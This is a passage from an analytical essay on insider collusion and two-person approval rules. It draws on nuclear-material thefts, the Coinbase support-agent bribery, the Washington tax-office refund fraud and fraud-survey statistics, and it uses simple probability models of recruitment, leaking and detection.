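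Camp and Williams examined seven cases of theft or sabotage described in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Insider Threat Case Studies at Radiological and Nuclear Facilities*. Three offenders were thieves with no known partner, one was Wilkinson, and two were directors who used other employees. Nobody has identified the seventh, who opened an emergency oil drain valve at the Doel 4 reactor in Belgium. Two of seven is similar to the RAND rate, but the collection is tiny and was meant to provide instructive examples.

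The lone thieves exploited security gaps so large that an accomplice would not have helped much. Leonid Smirnov, a chemical engineer at the Luch plant in Podolsk, Russia, took small amounts of highly enriched uranium while his colleagues were out of the room. By 1992 he had about 1.5 kilograms. The plant didn't know anything was missing, and police caught him by chance while investigating stolen batteries. David Dale, a temporary worker at a General Electric nuclear plant in North Carolina, walked in with the night shift in 1979 and went through an unlocked door to take uranium from a store. At Los Alamos, a radiation monitor at the exit detected a piece of plutonium-contaminated gold that the technician Alex Maestas was carrying.

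The largest group was at Elektrokhimpribor, another Russian plant. Its director of stable isotope production recruited eight other employees, including engineers, chemists, technicians and the deputy head of finance. They drew off 5–10% of an isotope solution to sell and topped up the rest with distilled water. Camp and Williams think the group benefited from its mix of access and knowledge. It isn't clear that they had to get around any formal approval rule, but one person would presumably find it hard to hide a theft that involved production, dilution and sale. Other workers knew and kept quiet, saying there was no other way to make money.

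At Radioisotope Factory No. 45 in Russia, a director named Kalinovsky needed false forms to get a shipment of iridium-192 through customs as a different isotope, and he coerced his staff into producing them. Customs officials eventually noticed that the radiation did not match the forms.

In 1998, insiders at one of Russia's largest nuclear weapons facilities tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, potentially enough for a bomb. Russia's Federal Security Service claimed credit for stopping them. Bunn and Sagan don't give the number of plotters or their jobs, so we can't tell whether they needed each other to get past a control. Still, the attempt suggests that the threat from groups of insiders is more than theoretical.

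### Grievance, money, a new employer and a cause

Insiders who act out of grievance are the least likely to have partners. Six of the 18 lone insiders in the RAND study acted out of frustration, emotional disturbance or some idiosyncratic reason, while 11 of the 12 insider-only groups acted for gain. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that other people may not trust someone who is unstable, and that many lone offenders felt an anger that nobody around them shared. Even colleagues who sympathize with an employee angry about a missed promotion have little reason to risk prison for him.

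Money is an easier motive to share. The insider-only groups stole repeatedly in 83% of their cases, compared with 44% for lone insiders and 31% for insiders working with outsiders. Hoffman and colleagues think many members of such groups saw the thefts as a second wage. These groups are therefore a poor guide to a single, drastic act that would expose everyone involved, since someone willing to steal small amounts regularly may refuse to take part in one. The sums that motivate insiders can be small, though, as with Smirnov, who wanted a new stove and refrigerator.

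A new employer can reward a thief and give him a place to use what he steals. It can also take the place of an inside partner by supplying funds or technical help. In six of the thefts that Collins and colleagues studied, a foreign organisation contacted the insider first and then provided such help. In 11 others, the insider made the approach and received no apparent help with the theft, and nine of those 11 insiders fitted the profile of someone acting mostly alone. Most of the thieves stole while still employed but shortly before leaving, so they often had valid access and did not need a colleague who was staying.

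*A cause* can attract people who expect to gain nothing. Herbig found that 68% of the spies who began after 1990 received no payment, although some of them were caught before they could deliver anything. Money was a motive for 28% of them, down from 45% of those who began in the 1980s, and divided loyalties were a motive for 22%. People often act for both a cause and money. Two supervisors at an armoured-car company, drawn by both money and ideology, gave the Order, a white supremacist group, the information it needed to steal $3.6 million.

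People with a cause can also act alone. Bunn and Sagan believe that Bruce Ivins, a senior scientist at the US Army's infectious disease institute, probably sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. They think he mainly wanted to renew national interest in the threat of anthrax, though he also stood to gain professionally. He already worked with anthrax, and they mention no accomplice.

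Hoffman and colleagues expected ideology to be the main motive for a nuclear crime, but it played a part in only a few of their cases. The assassination of the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi is a better example of insiders acting on a shared cause. In June 1984 her government attacked Sikh separatists who had taken over the Golden Temple in Amritsar. Officials suggested moving her Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter of her compound, but she refused because it would damage her reputation as a secular leader. That October two of the guards, a longtime favourite of hers and a recent addition, conspired to kill her. Both were personal guards, so either could probably have reached her alone. But the attack on the temple had given both a reason to act at the same time, so their decisions were hardly independent.

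## How the groups formed

In the groups whose origins are on record, an outsider with money, a manager or a relative typically made the first approach, and new members then brought in people they already knew. Few groups began with one person asking colleagues at random. This matters for premise 2 because the illustrative calculation for a 3-of-5 rule treated every colleague as equally likely to agree, but people looking for partners choose whom to ask, and some of them can ask at very little risk.

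### An outsider pays, and an insider recruits

A car salesman started one of the best-described rings, which appears in *Spotlight On*, a CERT study of insiders and organised crime (King, 2012). He befriended a customer and learned that the customer's job at a credit-reporting company was to enter and change credit records. He offered the customer $150 for each record altered, so that people with poor credit could get car loans. The customer then recruited colleagues, until five people in low-level jobs were taking part. Each week the salesman dropped off a list of names and the money.

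The company had a process for verifying changes to credit reports, but two of the five had the authority to override it. King doesn't say whether the first employee chose them for that reason. Either way, the salesman needed only one employee who knew the others, and did not have to find out who held the authority or risk approaching them himself.

The evidence is less clear on how often outsiders start such schemes. In 2019 figures from the Software Engineering Institute, outsiders had recruited or induced 157 of the malicious insiders (14.0%), and competitors 29 (2.4%). The institute also counted 238 insiders who worked with an outsider. If all 157 are among those 238, outsiders started about two-thirds of the partnerships. The other insiders either looked for a buyer themselves or left no record of who approached whom. The institute gives no figure for insiders recruited by colleagues,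 which would be more relevant to a two-person rule.

King found a much higher share, with outsiders approaching employees in 14 of 24 cases. But he selected those cases for their links to organised crime, and almost all of them involved an outside partner, so they are no guide to how often outsiders recruit insiders in general. They are more useful for comparing groups with each other. King lists the number of insiders in each case and, for most, whether an insider led the group:

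| Insiders in the group | An insider led | An outsider led | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Two or more | 6 | 4 | 2 |

Among the groups whose leader is known, an insider led six of the ten with several insiders and three of the nine with only one. The difference could easily be chance, but it makes sense, because an outsider can often get what he wants from one employee, while an insider is better placed to build a team within the organisation.

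Outsiders succeeded in recruiting employees who were short of money. Members of the mafia approached a bank teller who was heavily in debt, and he sold them customers' details for several years. A service representative in financial difficulty agreed to sell Social Security records for $15 to $20 each. Another scheme began with an employee of an insurance company, and the group recruited staff at several banks. Spreading the approaches across banks presumably made them safer, since a teller who refused at one bank would have no reason to warn the others.

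### Bribed support staff

In a recent case, outsiders stole customer data from Coinbase, the largest cryptocurrency exchange in the United States, by buying access from low-paid workers. Coinbase announced in May 2025 that criminals had "bribed and recruited a group of rogue overseas support agents" (*Protecting Our Customers*, 2025). The criminals used the data to trick customers into handing over their cryptocurrency, and demanded $20 million from Coinbase, which refused to pay.

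How many support agents took part in the Coinbase data theft, and who recruited them, is disputed. *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers* (Weiss, 2025) describes a lawsuit against TaskUs, which ran customer support for Coinbase from Indore, India. The plaintiffs allege that one TaskUs employee began stealing data in September 2024, and that she and an accomplice then recruited co-workers. The buyers of the data allegedly paid $200 for each photograph of a customer's account. Citing a former employee, the plaintiffs also allege that team leaders and operations managers took part.

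TaskUs calls these allegations meritless and says it found only two employees who stole data. It told Fortune (2025) that a much broader criminal campaign had recruited the two and had also affected other companies working for Coinbase. Both sides have an interest in how many employees were involved, since the plaintiffs are suing TaskUs and TaskUs would prefer the breach to be small. TaskUs fired 226 people in Indore in January 2025, and the plaintiffs say it did so because it could not tell who was involved. Some of the plaintiffs' figures look doubtful. They say the employee sometimes took 200 photographs in a day, which would have brought in $40,000 at $200 each.

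Even if the plaintiffs' version is correct, the extra recruits probably helped copy more customer accounts rather than get past a control. Each support agent could already open accounts as part of the job, without another agent's approval. In the credit-reporting ring, by contrast, two of the recruits could switch off the check that would have stopped the others. The Coinbase case is good evidence that outsiders can bribe some workers in a large, poorly paid pool, but much weaker evidence that they could bribe one particular approver.

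The Coinbase breach also suggests that case counts can miss a group. According to Insurance Journal's *Coinbase Says Bribed Workers Leaked Data to Hacker Seeking $20 Million* (2025), Coinbase had dismissed several agents in earlier months for collecting information they did not need, but it concluded only when the ransom demand arrived that they had all belonged to one campaign. Anyone who counted the dismissals before then might have recorded several insiders acting alone.

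### Brokers, managers and relatives

A licensing examiner at a department of motor vehicles and nine accomplices sold fraudulent identity cards and driver's licences, typically made by putting a client's photograph on a real customer's record. The examiner ran the ring, which was larger than the four-person licence ring that Gardner and colleagues describe. Four of the accomplices were fellow employees with smaller roles, and the other five were three brokers and two recruiters from outside the department. The department's computer system was supposed to check Social Security numbers with the federal agency that issues them, but the employees found a way round this. King puts the ring's profits at $800,000.

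The division of labour made it easier for employees to join. The brokers and recruiters presumably dealt with the clients, most of whom were immigrants without legal status, so employees did not have to find buyers themselves. Someone who would never have set up such a scheme might still have agreed to process a few applications for a share of the money.

Managers can recruit from the people who report to them. Four of King's 24 cases involved managers, who drew subordinates into the crime and used their knowledge of the organisation's procedures to get round its checks. One of these cases, at a department of motor vehicles, caused losses of $250,000. The only case in King's list with that loss had four insiders, one of whom led it, and no outsiders. A manager with three willing subordinates could satisfy many approval rules without further help. The director at the Russian plant Elektrokhimpribor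 recruited an even larger group, eight employees from his own workplace, to steal isotopes.

It can be hard to tell recruited subordinates from deceived ones. King counts four insiders in the Washington tax-office refund fraud, and Miller found at least nine unwitting helpers in the same case.

Family and romantic ties brought in people who might not have joined for money alone. The branch manager who sold the details of 25 bank customers for $1,000 each turned the offer down at first. His father, who had met the buyer in prison and put the two in touch, eventually persuaded him. In another case that Cummings and colleagues describe, a bank employee printed customers' account details and gave them to her boyfriend. He passed them to associates in New York, who recruited homeless and destitute people to pose as the customers and withdraw money. The losses exceeded $235,000.

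In both cases the relative or partner was an outsider, so they would not have been able to give a second approval. When both people work for the victim, as the father and son who robbed an armoured car in the RAND study did, one can give the approval the other needs. An organisation that assigns two employees to check each other may not know that they are cousins or live together.

Some groups formed among equals. Cummings and colleagues describe two programmers who were unhappy in their jobs, wanted to work for a competitor, and stole intellectual property together. Other insiders already belonged to a criminal group, so nobody had to take the risk of recruiting them at work. One member of an organised crime family had access to a law enforcement intelligence database and used it to steal personal details for the family, which paid him in gifts, drugs and cash.

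### What co-offenders say about how they joined

Case files describe what people did better than why they agreed to take part. *The Ties that Bind* (Free and Murphy, 2015) draws instead on interviews with 37 people convicted of frauds ranging from false accounts to insider trading. Murphy explained in QSB Insight's *Partners in White Collar Crime* that the two researchers went into three American federal prisons to ask about individual motives, but almost 60% of the 63 prisoners they spoke to described involving other people.

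Free and Murphy sorted the partnerships by the bond between their members. For 21 of the 37 offenders, the bond was mainly practical. The partners wanted to enrich themselves, and working together was more convenient, more efficient or less risky than working alone. In most of these cases, one person suggested the fraud and others followed.

In a second group of cases, people with close social or working ties colluded to make their organisation look better. The recruiter was often a charismatic chief executive who appealed to his followers' pride, and colleagues who might have become witnesses chose to ignore the fraud. The remaining frauds involved spouses, relatives or close friends, who joined out of loyalty.

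Practical bonds were the most common, and the interviews suggest that a shared interest in money is often enough. Keeping relatives and old friends out of the same chain of approvals would therefore probably reduce the risk less than if most rings depended on deep personal trust. But the interviews covered only people who had joined a fraud, so they can't show how many others refused. People in prison may also prefer to remember the fraud as somebody else's idea.

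Murphy also surveyed the prisoners, as well as auditors and people who had witnessed a fraud, about the workplace where the fraud occurred. In 39% of responses, the workplace had what she calls an instrumental climate, in which people pursue their own or the organisation's benefit without concern for ethics. She does not claim that this share applies to all frauds. She found that such a climate can exist in one small part of an organisation without top management knowing. An approver's willingness to join a fraud may therefore depend less on his character than on his team, and two approvers from the same team may both be willing for the same reason.

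### Misconduct among financial advisers

It is hard to test whether colleagues corrupt one another, because dishonest people may choose to work together. Dimmock, Gerken and Graham (2018) avoided this problem in *Is Fraud Contagious?* by studying mergers between American financial advisory firms, which gave many advisers new colleagues they had not chosen.

Suppose two similar advisers work for the same firm, one in Atlanta and one in Boston. The firm merges with another, and each adviser's branch combines with the other firm's branch in the same city. Only the newcomers in Atlanta have a history of misconduct. If the Atlanta adviser is then more likely to commit misconduct than the Boston one, a firm-wide policy or incentive can't explain the difference. The adviser also can't have caused the newcomers' earlier misconduct, because they had not yet met.

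Advisers whose new colleagues had such a history were 37% more likely to commit misconduct, but the starting rate was low. *Is Fraud Contagious?* (Dimmock, Gerken and Graham, 2015), an earlier version of the study covering 483 mergers, found that 1.80% of advisers committed misconduct in the three years after a merger. A 37% increase would raise that to about 2.5%, or seven more advisers in every thousand. *How One Bad Employee Can Corrupt a Whole Team* (Dimmock and Gerken, 2018) expresses the same effect differently, with each case of misconduct leading to an average of 0.59 more cases among colleagues.

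The finding held up well to the checks in the earlier version. The researchers assigned each adviser at random to one of the firm's merged branches and repeated the analysis 5,000 times, and the real effect was far larger than any produced by random assignment. Supervisors with a history of misconduct did not explain the effect. It seemed stronger between advisers of similar age or the same ethnicity, although the evidence for that difference was weaker.

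This is a study of influence rather than recruitment. The misconduct consisted of substantiated customer complaints about things an adviser can do alone, such as making unauthorised trades or trading only to generate commissions. The results still matter for rules that require several approvers, because people partly pick up a willingness to break the rules from those around them, so it will tend to cluster in particular offices. But the great majority of advisers who acquired colleagues with a bad record had no case of misconduct in the next three years, so working beside a wrongdoer does not make most people willing partners.

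### Why some people can ask safely

A person who asks a colleague to join a crime risks being reported. The risk is lower when the two trust each other, when the crime starts with small steps, or when the person asking is more senior.

Trust helps because a recruiter can often guess how someone they know will answer. If Ana has heard Ben complain about money for two years and has seen him pad his expenses, she can guess far better than a stranger could. She also knows which colleagues not to ask. Ben can be more confident that she isn't testing him and won't name him if she is caught. This may be why family and friends recruited so many of the spies in Herbig's study.

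Small steps let the recruiter delay the dangerous step of openly asking someone to join a fraud. Murphy told QSB Insight that the frauds meant to benefit an organisation began with aggressive readings of the accounting rules and only later became blatant. Ana might first ask Ben to release a payment on a Friday because the invoice will arrive on Monday, and it does. A month later she asks again, and this time the invoice never comes. Ben may let it go, since reporting it would mean explaining why he released the first payment. By the time Ana offers him a share of the money, he cannot report her without admitting what he has already done. If he had objected earlier, she could have apologised and called it a mistake.

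Refusing a superior is riskier than refusing a subordinate. A manager can present an improper request as an instruction, and an employee who suspects something may reasonably worry about losing her job if she is wrong. The manager can also decide whom to hire, promote or move to another team, and so can put willing people in the right posts before asking them for anything. A junior employee who needs a superior's approval can do none of this. A rule that requires two signatures is therefore likely to hinder the junior signatory more than the senior one, even though it applies equally to both.

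Murphy recommends job rotation and compulsory holidays during which someone else does the absent person's work. Both would give a pair less time to build trust, and a replacement might find out what the pair was doing. Neither would help much against a manager who chooses the replacement.

### Approaches that failed

People sometimes refuse to take part, and some of them report the offer, as a Tesla employee did in 2020 after being offered a bribe. Collections of completed offences tend to leave out such cases.

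The branch manager's first answer to his father's friend was a different kind of refusal. Cummings and colleagues mention no report to the bank at that stage, and the offer evidently stayed open long enough for his father to persuade him to accept. His refusal alone did not protect the bank. If he had reported the first approach, he would probably have stopped the fraud before it began, but he would also have exposed his father's friend and perhaps his father.

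Nobody has published how many support agents turned down or reported the criminals in the Coinbase case, so it is unclear how easily the criminals found willing agents or how risky it was to ask.

King recommends training staff to recognise such approaches and report them through a confidential channel, so that they need not fear the consequences. A higher rate of reporting can protect an organisation even if just as many employees are willing to collude.

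### A simple model of recruitment

A short calculation shows how much reporting matters. Suppose a wrongdoer approaches people one at a time. Each person joins with probability q, reports the approach with probability r, or refuses and keeps quiet. A quiet refusal costs the wrongdoer only time, so the outcome depends on whether the next person to do anything else joins or reports. The chance that this person joins is q/(q + r). If there are enough people to ask, the chance of gaining m partners before anyone reports is:

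(q/(q + r))^m

All the values that follow are invented for illustration. Take first an ordinary employee who needs two partners. Each colleague has a 5% chance of joining and a 20% chance of reporting:

(0.05/0.25)² = 0.04, or 4%

Now take a leader who has chosen loyal staff and needs three partners. Each has a 30% chance of joining and a 5% chance of reporting:

(0.30/0.35)³ ≈ 0.63, or 63%

The leader is far more likely to succeed despite needing an extra partner, even though most of the staff would still refuse. Much of the advantage comes from the fact that those who refuse rarely report the approach. If the ordinary employee's colleagues were no more willing to join but only 1% of them would report the approach, the employee's chance of success would rise from 4% to (0.05/0.06)², or 69%.

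These figures assume that the wrongdoer can keep asking more people. If a rule names the m people who must approve, all of them have to join, and a single refusal blocks the act even if no one reports it. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them join is q^m, which is 0.25% for the employee and 2.7% for the leader. Many real rules fall between these extremes because they accept approval from any few members of a small group. The table includes a case with four possible partners.

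| People the wrongdoer can ask | Employee who needs two partners | Leader who needs three partners |
|---|---|---|
| As many as necessary | 4% | 63% |
| Any of four colleagues | 1% | 8% |
| Only the named approvers | 0.25% | 2.7% |

On these numbers, limiting the choice of approvers greatly constrains a leader with loyal staff. But legitimate work stops whenever a named approver is ill or on holiday, and the protection depends on someone other than the leader choosing the names.

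The assumption of independence is the least realistic part of the last row. Suppose there is an even chance that the leader's whole team is devoted, in which case each member would join with probability 55%, and otherwise each would join with probability 5%. The average is still 30%. But the chance that all three named approvers join is now:

½ × 0.55³ + ½ × 0.05³ ≈ 0.08, or 8%

That is three times the figure for independent decisions. The evidence on workplace climates and financial advisers suggests that real approvers' decisions are correlated in a similar way, though nobody has measured how strongly.

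The model also gives every candidate the same q and r, whereas a sensible wrongdoer would ask the most promising people first and might test them with a small request. Willingness may change as the group grows, since a fourth person may be reassured that three others have joined or alarmed that so many people know. The model assumes that one report ends the scheme, although managers sometimes ignore reports or are part of the scheme themselves. It ignores the person who refuses quietly and reports months later. It also stops when the last partner joins, although any partner may still confess, quarrel or make a mistake while the offence continues.

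## Whether larger groups were caught sooner

Premise 3 of the argument is that organisations tend to catch groups of colluding insiders early, but the best available figures don't support it. In fraud examiners' cases, frauds by three or more people typically lasted about a year, the same as frauds by one person. Duration varied far more with the offender's seniority. These figures cover only discovered frauds, and several biases distort them in different directions.

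### Leaks and cover

Each extra member is another person who may confess, boast or make a mistake. Suppose each member has the same chance p of giving the group away in any year, independently of the others. A group of n people then stays hidden for t years with probability:

(1 − p)^(nt)

The exponent is the number of person-years of secrecy, so two people who keep a secret for ten years run the same risk as 20 people who keep it for one. The table uses 11 people and 20 years because those are roughly the size and length of a fraud at the tax office in Washington, DC.

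| Yearly chance that each member leaks | One person hidden for 20 years | 11 people hidden for 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 67% | 1% |
| 0.5% | 90% | 33% |

A small change in p has a large effect on a group's chance of avoiding detection. If p is 2%, a fraud of that size and length is very unlikely, but if p is 0.5%, one such group in three would last that long without being caught.

But an extra member can also hide evidence or get the group past another control. Suppose Ana is stealing from her firm, and Ben's checks give her a 30% chance of being caught in any year. If Ben joins her, the chance falls to 10%, since only the auditors are left to notice. Each member also has a 2% chance of leaking. These numbers are invented, but they show how the two effects compare over five years:

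- Ana alone stays hidden with probability (0.70 × 0.98)⁵ ≈ 15%.
- Ana and Ben stay hidden with probability (0.90 × 0.98²)⁵ ≈ 48%.
- Ana, Ben and nine others who provide no cover stay hidden with probability (0.90 × 0.98¹¹)⁵ ≈ 19%.

Recruiting Ben triples Ana's chance of lasting five years. The nine useless recruits undo most of that gain, but the group of 11 is still slightly more likely to last five years than Ana alone. It would need 14 members to be less likely. A group's size is therefore little help in predicting how long it will last unless we also know what each member does.

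### An estimate from exposed secrets

There is very little evidence on the value of p. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) estimated it from three secrets that insiders eventually exposed: the US National Security Agency's PRISM programme of internet surveillance; the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service withheld penicillin from men with syphilis; and the FBI's use of unsound forensic tests. The paper's formula differs slightly from the one above but gives almost the same answer when p is small.

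| Secret | People assumed to know | Years until exposure | Leaks per million person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 |

At these rates, 11 people would have a 95% to 99.9% chance of keeping a secret for 20 years, but the estimates are not meant for small fraud rings. Grimes wanted to show that conspiracies such as faking the moon landings would have needed too many people to stay secret, so he chose figures that favoured the conspirators. For example, he counted the agency's entire staff as party to PRISM. If only 300 of them had known, the estimate of p would be about 100 times higher.

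The estimates also can't show whether larger groups leak sooner, because the model assumes that they do. Grimes took the time until exposure and divided the risk among everyone he assumed was involved. If his figures are accepted as they stand, his three cases show no such pattern, since the PRISM group was 60 times the size of the FBI group and took just as long to be exposed.

His assumption that a single leak ends a conspiracy looks doubtful even in his own cases. Frederic Whitehurst, who exposed the FBI's methods, had written several hundred letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997, and they ignored him. People raised ethical questions about the Tuskegee study in the mid-1960s, but it continued until 1972. A leak seems to end an offence only if it reaches someone willing and able to act on it.

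The version of the model for shrinking groups also has a mathematical problem. In Grimes's example, a group of 5,000 conspirators halves every ten years. The chance that the secret has come out rises to 12% after 14 years and then falls, which is impossible because a secret can't become secret again. Adding up the risk year by year gives about 20% after 14 years, rising towards 30%. The problem doesn't affect groups of constant size, so the calculation for 11 people is still valid.

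### Duration and loss

Larger groups steal more. In the 2026 edition of ACFE's survey of fraud examiners, the median loss was $55,000 for one perpetrator, $125,000 for two, and $324,000 for three or more. Median losses also rise with duration, from $40,000 for frauds lasting up to six months to over $1.1 million for those lasting more than five years. Groups may steal more because their frauds last longer, but these figures don't establish that.

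In the survey data, larger groups were not caught sooner. The table gives the median number of months from the start of a fraud to its detection in four editions of the survey, starting with ACFE's *2020 Report to the Nations* (2020) and *Occupational Fraud 2022* (2022).

| Edition | One perpetrator | Two | Three or more | Employee | Manager | Owner or executive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 14 | 14 | 15 | 12 | 18 | 24 |
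| 2022 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 8 | 16 | 18 |
| 2024 | 12 | 12 | 14 | 8 | 18 | 24 |
| 2026 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 8 | 14 | 23 |

In 2026, groups of three or more caused about six times the loss that lone offenders did over the same number of months, or about $27,000 a month compared with $4,600. A group may have access to more accounts, include someone who can approve larger payments, or choose a bigger target because the proceeds must be shared. The median loss for a pair was $125,000, which is $62,500 each if they share it equally, not much more than the lone offender's $55,000. None of this shows how well a group hides its theft.

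If frauds came to light only through leaks by members, frauds by pairs would last about half as long as those by lone offenders, and frauds by groups of three about a third as long. Since the median for lone offenders is 12 months, the medians would be about six months for pairs and four for groups of three. The survey shows nothing like this, so either leaks by members account for few detections or partners provide enough cover to offset them.

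But the survey can't rule out a leak rate that would matter over a longer period. Suppose a lone offender typically lasts 12 months, and each added partner only adds a 2% yearly chance of a leak. One partner would shorten the typical duration by about ten days, far too little to show up in medians that ACFE reports in whole months. Over 20 years, the same leak rate per partner would almost certainly expose a group of 11. The figures are therefore good evidence that groups don't collapse within months, but weak evidence about how many people can keep a secret for decades.

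Seniority has a much clearer effect. In every edition, frauds by owners and executives lasted at least twice as long as those by ordinary employees. Cummings and colleagues found the same pattern in American court cases, where managers' frauds lasted 33 months on average, compared with 18 months for other insiders. A manager can explain away a discrepancy, override a check or tell a subordinate to stop asking questions. A junior employee who is forced by a rule to find a partner may therefore be caught fairly soon even if he finds one, while a senior person might last longer alone than with several junior helpers.

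King's organised-crime cases also don't settle whether larger groups were caught sooner. The bank teller who sold customers' details to the mafia did so for several years with no other insider recorded, while the fraud at the Washington tax office, for which King lists four insiders, lasted far longer.

### The Washington tax-office fraud

Harriette Walters, a mid-level manager in the District of Columbia's property tax office, stole $48.1 million between 1989 and 2007 by issuing refunds that the city did not owe. At least one other employee knew the method before she began stealing. DCist reported prosecutors' finding that someone in the office taught it to her in the mid-1980s, while Accounting Today reported that she learned the basics from colleagues after starting there in 1981.

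Walters and her staff approved the refunds, and people outside the office turned the cheques into money. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Maryland, in *Federal and local law enforcement officials announce arrests and raids* (2007), most of the cheques that investigators had found by then went into the accounts of sham companies that her relatives controlled, including a supposed plumbing and heating business. Her niece alone deposited more than $24 million.

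One of the outsiders also removed a control. Walter Jones, a manager at Walters's bank, met her as a customer in the mid-1990s, and she gave him about $1,000 at a time for help with her banking. From 2000 to 2006 he deposited 61 of the fraudulent cheques, worth $17.9 million. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Maryland reported in *Former Bank Manager Sentenced to Over 6 Years in Prison* (2009) that he received at least $366,000 for this. An honest employee in his position might have asked why a stranger was bringing in a city cheque for several hundred thousand dollars. Jones could have exposed the fraud at any point in those seven years, but his involvement also meant that one fewer person was likely to report it.

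#### How many people knew

Eleven people pleaded guilty, including Walters, her brother, her niece and Jones. Others were a former employee of the federal tax service and his wife. Walters is the only one of the 11 whom prosecutors identified as working at the city tax office. When agents arrested her in November 2007, they also arrested a second employee of the office, but that person was not among those who pleaded guilty. The Washington Times (2009) called Walters the only city employee charged, which conflicts with the announcement of the arrests.

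The convictions therefore establish one knowing insider and ten outsiders, whereas King's list has four insiders. On that count, the largest and longest of these frauds involved no proven collusion among the victim's insiders. It depended on colleagues who were unaware or silent, and Miller counted at least nine unwitting helpers.

It's hard to tell which colleagues were unaware of the fraud and which knew but kept quiet. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the city council, found that Walters had given co-workers about $1.2 million. She paid for tuition, mortgages, rent and trips. Washington Examiner's *Probe* reports that the investigators found that rumours about her, including speculation that she was a drug dealer, never reached senior managers. The investigators could not establish that any of the co-workers knew the refunds were false. They also reported that Walters had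 a saying, "Snitches get stitches", according to Washington City Paper's *Harriette Walters* (2008). If so, co-workers had reason to keep quiet out of fear as well as because of her gifts.

#### Why it lasted

Walters issued 239 false refund cheques, and in her peak years they accounted for more than a third of the money the city paid out in tax refunds. Yet external auditors concluded that the critical controls were working. The Washington Examiner's *Report urges independent, anti-corruption post* (2008) reports that several agencies had seen parts of the fraud but did not work together. The Washington Times (2008) reported that the office lacked formal procedures to ensure that refunds were genuine.

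With controls this weak, it is unclear how much Walters needed her partners' cover. The Washington Times (2011) reported that a tax examiner in the same office stole over $414,000 through false refunds in about four years. She started several months before Walters's arrest and continued long after it. She paid some of the money into other people's accounts, so she may have had helpers, but she evidently didn't need a network of 11 to go unnoticed for years, even in an office that had just been through the worst fraud in the city's history.

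The fraud also looks less improbable under the leak model once we stop assuming that everyone took part throughout. Jones deposited cheques for about seven years, not 18. If the other nine outsiders were also involved for seven years each, an assumption made only for the calculation, the total is:

18 + (10 × 7) = 88 person-years

At a yearly leak rate of 2% per person, the chance of keeping the secret for 88 person-years is 0.98⁸⁸, or about 17%. At 0.5% it is about 64%. Multiplying 11 people by 20 years gives 220 person-years, which makes the group's survival seem much less likely than it was.

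In November 2007, about 100 agents searched seven properties in the District and Maryland and arrested five people. By then, investigators had found only 42 of the cheques, worth $16 million, a third of the eventual total. A judge later sentenced Walters to 17½ years in prison. The authorities recovered only about $10 million, according to Accounting Today's *D.C. Tax Scam Ringleader Sentenced to 17 ½ Years*. Nearly 30 employees, including Walters's managers, lost their jobs.

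### Tips and silence

In many other cases, someone reported behaviour like Walters's. In ACFE's 2026 edition, tips exposed 43% of frauds, almost three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%. Employees' tips therefore exposed roughly a quarter of all the frauds (0.43 × 0.55 ≈ 0.24).

The survey doesn't separate tips from accomplices and tips from bystanders who noticed something odd, so these tips can't all be counted as leaks by members of a group. Confession is the only category that clearly involves an offender, and it exposed 1% of frauds in ACFE's 2022 edition. Since half of frauds last at least a year and many last several, that figure implies that offenders confess at a rate of less than 1% per person per year. This rate is a floor for p, because an accomplice can also send an anonymous tip or make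 a mistake that an auditor spots. It suggests that voluntary confession would usually take a long time to expose a group.

If most reports come from bystanders, recruiting one of them can reduce the risk of a leak. Suppose five colleagues sit close enough to Ana's work to notice the fraud, and each has a 10% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that none of them does is 0.90⁵, or 59%. If all five join her and each then has a 2% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance that none of them gives her away rises to 0.98⁵, or 90%. Recruiting someone who would otherwise have known nothing adds risk, as in the leak model, but recruiting someone who would have seen the fraud anyway reduces it if joining makes him less likely to report it.

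Ana may not even need to recruit them. In 85% of the incidents in the 2004 banking study by the Secret Service and CERT, someone else knew and the offence still went ahead. Where those people were colleagues or friends rather than accomplices, their knowledge evidently did not lead to a report in time. So more people could expose an offence than take part in it, and many of them stay silent.

Who receives a tip also matters. Of the people in the 2026 survey who reported a fraud informally, 32% first told their direct supervisor, the most common choice. If that supervisor belongs to the group, as in the RAND study's thefts from the post office and from parking meters, the offenders learn of the report. A confidential channel to someone outside the team avoids this. Organisations with a formal reporting mechanism detected frauds after a median of 11 months, against 17 months for those without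 one. The mechanism probably does not explain the whole gap, because an organisation that sets up a hotline is likely to have better controls in general.

The fastest methods of detection don't depend on anyone's willingness to talk. Median durations in the 2026 edition were:

| How the fraud came to light | Median months |
|---|---|
| Surveillance or monitoring | 6 |
| Automated monitoring of transactions | 7 |
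| Reconciling accounts | 8 |
| Tip | 12 |
| External audit | 18 |
| Notification by police | 24 |

Part of this pattern must reflect the type of fraud, since a camera can catch someone emptying a till but not someone inflating revenue. Even so, it suggests that adding a check whose result goes to an independent person could end a group's collusion sooner than adding another approver from the same office would.

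### Biases in the comparison

A direct comparison of lone offenders and groups can mislead because recruiting takes time. Suppose 100 thieves start alone, and each takes on a partner if still undetected after a year. Investigators catch half of them in the first year and record them as lone offenders. The other 50 enter the statistics as pairs, and every one of them has lasted longer than any of the lone thieves, even if the partners made no difference. This bias makes groups look better at hiding than they are. If the bias is large, partners do tend to get a fraud caught sooner, even though the medians in ACFE's data are equal.

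The survey's design has the opposite effect, because examiners report only their largest recent case. At the typical rates of loss in 2026, a lone offender needs about 22 months to steal $100,000, while a group of three or more needs less than four months. A lone fraud that ended quickly is probably too small to be an examiner's largest case, so the survey tends to include lone offenders whose frauds lasted longer. Among all frauds, lone offenders may be caught considerably sooner than these medians suggest.

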